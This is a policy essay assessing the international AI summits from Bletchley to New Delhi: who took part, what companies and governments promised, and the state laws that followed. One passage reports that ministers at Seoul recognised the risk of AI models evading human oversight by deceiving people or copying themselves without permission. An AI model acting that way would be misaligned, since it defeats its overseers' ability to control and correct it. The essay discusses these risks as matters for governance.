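DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), by Konstantinos Komaitis, is one of the harshest accounts of the Paris summit. France had advertised civil society participation, but Komaitis wrote that groups found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. Governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and wrote the final statement with "government-only input".

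The timing supports part of this complaint, since EU governments had approved the text before the summit opened. Outsiders could only have influenced it earlier, through the steering committee and working groups that France had set up with members from several sectors.

Rights groups agreed with Komaitis about the result. The digital rights organisation Access Now described civil society's role as "ad-hoc and limited" in *AI Action Summit*. ARTICLE 19 alleged more specifically, in *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, that the summit amplified industry and sidelined *critical* groups. Euronews (2025) compared the event to a tech fair, with corporate side events and a DJ to close the first day.

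Other attendees were more hopeful. Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that the French had done "a good job of broadening the tent". Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, hoped Paris would be "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), the researcher Faisal Lalani said the summit had certainly included non-Western countries, but that they still needed proportional representation in global institutions. Laura Kupe, who was also positive, had helped host an official side event, so the favourable witnesses have interests too.

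Much of the disagreement depends on whether people attended the official summit or its side events. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, counts around 100 side events over about ten days. Griffin was talking about these events when she said she had never been to a big AI gathering where people criticized market concentration so sharply. Critics could speak freely in Paris, but mostly at events where governments were not making decisions.

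### New Delhi: open to the public, except on the main day

India opened its summit to the general public, which no earlier host had done. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had signed the joint statement at Bletchley, called this "revolutionary" in a last-day panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026). She said that no other AI conference she had attended had included the community "in any considerable way", and mentioned college students and "aunties".

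Nelson also criticised the summit's timing. It overlapped with Lunar New Year and Ramadan, which she thought had probably affected attendance; an audience member had just remarked on how few Chinese participants there were. According to Alanoca and Okolo, she also objected that organisers excluded civil society from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Tennison recalls that "most attendees" could not get in that day. If so, the organisers were probably protecting important guests rather than singling out critics, though the critics still missed the most important session.

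Crowd size is poor evidence of inclusion. Computing's *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit* describes busloads of women from rural villages and says that all of society seemed to be represented. Tennison saw students "shipped in" to boost the numbers. Neither account shows that these visitors had any say in the programme.

Gupta analysed 793 public events on the programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Everyone else organised the remaining 200 or so. Company heads had their own roundtable, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had no platform of similar rank.

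Sinha drew a similar conclusion during the summit, describing a "heavily industry-driven agenda" with little room to discuss harms or regulation. Sinha relied partly on an analysis by the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Gupta founded. Alanoca and Okolo cite Sinha, so the three articles probably rely on the same count.

Sinha attributes the agenda to the host governments rather than to corporate capture, the usual explanation. In this view, France and India both ran their summits as trade events because they wanted investment in domestic AI. India then defined "democratization" narrowly, as wider access to data and infrastructure for its own companies. Sinha's explanation fits Gupta's figures, in which government bodies are the largest group of organisers, better than the claim that companies were in charge does.

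### Access without influence

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) published the fullest version of the complaint on Tech Policy Press a month after the Indian summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that governments have gradually given civil society and academics more access without giving them more influence over decisions. Elonnai Hickok and Jason Pielemeier run the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation that brings companies and campaigners together. Shashank Mohan and Jhalak Kakkar work at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi.

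Hickok and colleagues held a side event in New Delhi that drew over 400 people, and they credit India with setting up working groups and expert groups and with putting civil society sessions on the official programme. Their involvement and their willingness to give credit make their criticism more persuasive than Amnesty International's. Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) described engagement on rights as "woefully absent from the start". But Hickok and colleagues say that the discussions in these groups and sessions had little connection to the decisions governments made. India granted inclusion on its own terms and could withdraw it, as it did on the day of Narendra Modi's speech. They call the result a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak but remain largely excluded from setting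 the agenda.

They trace the paradox to four faults in how the summits work:

- **No permanent organisation.** The summits have no secretariat and no open process for choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi, so groups cannot plan or raise money far ahead.
- **No follow-up.** Nobody formally checks at one summit whether governments kept the promises they made at the last.
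- **No fixed route for outside proposals.** Each host invents its own way of collecting them, often at the last minute.
- **No guarantee for poorer countries.** Their groups may find it harder to take part in Geneva, and India's focus on their needs may not last.

The claim about access describes too steady a trend, because Seoul had far fewer places for civil society than Bletchley. The claim about influence is plausible, but the article mostly shows that groups were absent from certain meetings. It does not trace a working group's proposal to the final text to show where governments dropped it. India has published its working groups' results, so somebody could compare them with the final text.

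Hickok and colleagues propose that future summits use "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of holding parallel events. They want hosts to commit to continuity and accountability, and to borrow procedures from internet governance bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, which have long taken outside contributions. They also think groups from poorer countries need help with research, coordination and developing their own agenda, in addition to travel funding.

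A smaller summit may still agree on more than a larger one. Tennison judged that the exclusive Bletchley summit came closest to concrete commitments. This is only weak evidence for keeping summits small, because Bletchley also had a narrower subject and took place before the change of administration in Washington. The proposal to mingle the tracks would not require a large summit, since a host could put just a dozen critics in the room where ministers negotiate.

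## What the summits produced and what became of it

Official texts and later events only partly support each of two common views of the summits, that they achieved little and that governments gave up on safety in Paris. The documents show what governments and companies promised and what they did afterwards, but not what would have happened without the summits. Any claim that a summit caused something therefore depends on timing and on how likely the same thing was to happen anyway.

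### Bletchley: a declaration without duties

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or developers fail to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the companies that build these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. China signed alongside the United States and the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

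None of this is binding. The signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they set no limit on any model and created no body to check on companies or on each other. They encouraged developers to be open, as the context allowed, about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. They also listed testing among the ways a developer could meet its responsibility, but did not ask anyone to hand over a model. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* therefore overstates the declaration in describing it as a call for developers to submit their models for safety testing.

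On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

The practical results were a scientific report and two new government bodies, the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each announced. Britain launched its institute at its own summit, so the connection is direct. The American institute's link to the summit is less clear, because the United States had been preparing its own broad AI policy, which it published just before the summit.

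Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day, thinks the summit pushed the United States to act. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he calls it a "forcing function for the world's superpower". The summit probably did affect when the United States acted. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government might well have wanted a testing body at some point without British prompting.

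Of the outcomes described here, the report is the one most clearly due to Bletchley, where governments commissioned it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a panel of international experts, who published an interim version for the Seoul summit and a full one in early 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. It cites several of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and outside assessments of them. No summit has made governments act on the report, though at least one British minister has used it to justify policy.

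Martin concedes that the Bletchley texts were "relatively thin on detail" and says the event was more a conference than a summit. He defends it by saying that nobody held such a conversation about the internet before it spread, and that the world has suffered from the internet's insecurity ever since. He also argues that bureaucracies, in which he includes big technology companies, need deadlines. Bletchley created a series of meetings, each of which would give officials and executives a date by which to have something to show.

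### Seoul: what the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments put that argument to the test. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official document, the companies promised to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that they would consider intolerable unless they reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them
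3. explain what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if they cannot bring the risk back down
4. publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit

The companies set their own thresholds, although they agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They may change their approach as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

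Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Not all twelve resulted from the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, two months before the first summit, at Bletchley.

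The other nine companies produced their frameworks after Seoul, and these are the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did. Some might have written a framework anyway, to reassure customers or to prepare for European law. But it is hard to believe that so many companies would have produced the same kind of document within ten months without a shared deadline.

What happened after the deadline supports Martin's argument too, though less happily. Eight months on, the total had not moved. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had broken the promise to publish, including all three Chinese ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework at all:

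- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

The remaining two companies had done less than they promised. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Two of the six had still published nothing by June 2026, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These were Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Nobody had the job of chasing them. (Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so it is not avoiding every outside commitment.)

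### What the frameworks are worth

Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check and probably the easiest to keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers accept that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

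Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. According to the summary of their findings, xAI, for example, has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. If that is right, xAI published a framework but did not keep the third promise, which the framework was meant to fulfil. No company scored higher than C+ overall. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

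Companies have also begun to retreat from the strongest promise. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no such exception, but it lets companies revise their approach, so they can argue that they are complying. Even so, a promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much weaker if it lapses whenever a rival goes ahead.

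### From a promise in Seoul to a law in California

Meta, for example, agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds and say what it would do if a model reached them. It published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would not release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the danger, and it would stop developing a "critical" one. The Seoul commitment probably led Meta to publish the framework, or at least determined when it did, because Meta had no comparable framework before.

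California then made such documents compulsory for the largest developers. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has applied to companies, including Meta, that train the models requiring the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, and secure unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

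The Seoul summit is less closely connected to this law than to Meta's framework. The idea of compulsory safety plans did not come from Seoul, since California legislators had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. That bill would have required written safety protocols and gone further than SB 53 in several ways, but the governor vetoed it. The summit probably made such documents common enough that a legislature could require them without asking most of the big companies to start from nothing. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly uses company frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account.

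California's SB 53 requires companies to be open about their rules but leaves the content of those rules largely up to them. It leaves out the most demanding part of the promise, since it does not define how much risk is too much or order a company to stop at a threshold. A company that no longer wants to pause can rewrite its framework, publish its reasons and comply with the new version. Meta, one of the four companies whose pause pledges the index describes as weaker, has since replaced its original framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

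New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. These reporting requirements go beyond the Seoul summit, where the companies made no specific promise to report incidents to governments.

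Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. In Seoul, companies had agreed only to consider the results of independent evaluations "as appropriate". The index recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its framework, and the Illinois law will soon all but require this.

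All three laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides state rules on AI, as Obernolte has proposed.

### The thresholds that governments left to companies

Governments also made a promise in Seoul, but it has produced less. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised the risks that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which these risks would become severe.

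The UK government announced this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The wording in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is softer. The ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition" of having proposals to consider before the Paris summit. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement.

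The Paris statement sets no thresholds for intolerable risk. This is the critics' strongest argument that the summits achieved little, because only governments could set common limits. Without those limits, each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable, and a company with lax limits can undercut a careful one.

### The institutes under new names

The safety institutes did better. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes by the Seoul summit, where the same ten countries that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley agreed with the EU to build a network for research and testing. CSIS sees Seoul as the moment the idea reached international scale, although the summit mostly formalized cooperation among governments that were already interested.

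Much of the case that governments then abandoned safety rests on the name changes in 2025. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

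The institute's work changed along with its name. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI that carry their own security risks.

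Yet the British government still worried about catastrophic risks, the concern that had dominated Bletchley. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, a minister cited Bengio's report to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister called the institute critical to dealing with this. The campaigners who had protested before Bletchley cared about discrimination and other everyday harms, and Britain gave up more of their agenda than of the agenda of those who feared catastrophe.

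Also in 2025, the American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It has continued to test models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do.

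Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that similar partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and that the Trump administration had renegotiated them. Trump and Vance therefore kept and expanded a programme they had inherited from Biden.

The US government went further over the summer. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that a June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department also ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 that month on national security grounds, within days of its release. The voluntary system is hard for outsiders to judge because the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, as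 CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The models' capabilities are a more likely cause of this than the Bletchley summit. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, some for less than $50 a run, and this had alarmed governments. Bletchley's contribution was probably that an office with staff, methods and company contacts already existed when Washington wanted one.

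### New Delhi: more signatures, fewer promises

India's summit in February 2026 ended with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which Fortune (2026) describes as non-binding. Safety, the sole subject of the first summit, is part of one of the declaration's seven "pillars", "secure and trusted AI". The others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and AI for science.

Reported numbers of signatories vary, mostly because more joined later. The National (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when the summit closed. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called all 88 signatories countries, though its list includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported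 89 countries and the EU. Brookings counts 91 countries and organisations besides the United States.

The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration include China, Russia, and both the US and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. They gave up very little for what looks like a diplomatic recovery. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. According to Brookings, the US representative, Michael Kratsios, repeated at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. A government can hold that position and still endorse the declaration, because the declaration doesn't require it to accept anyone else's rules.
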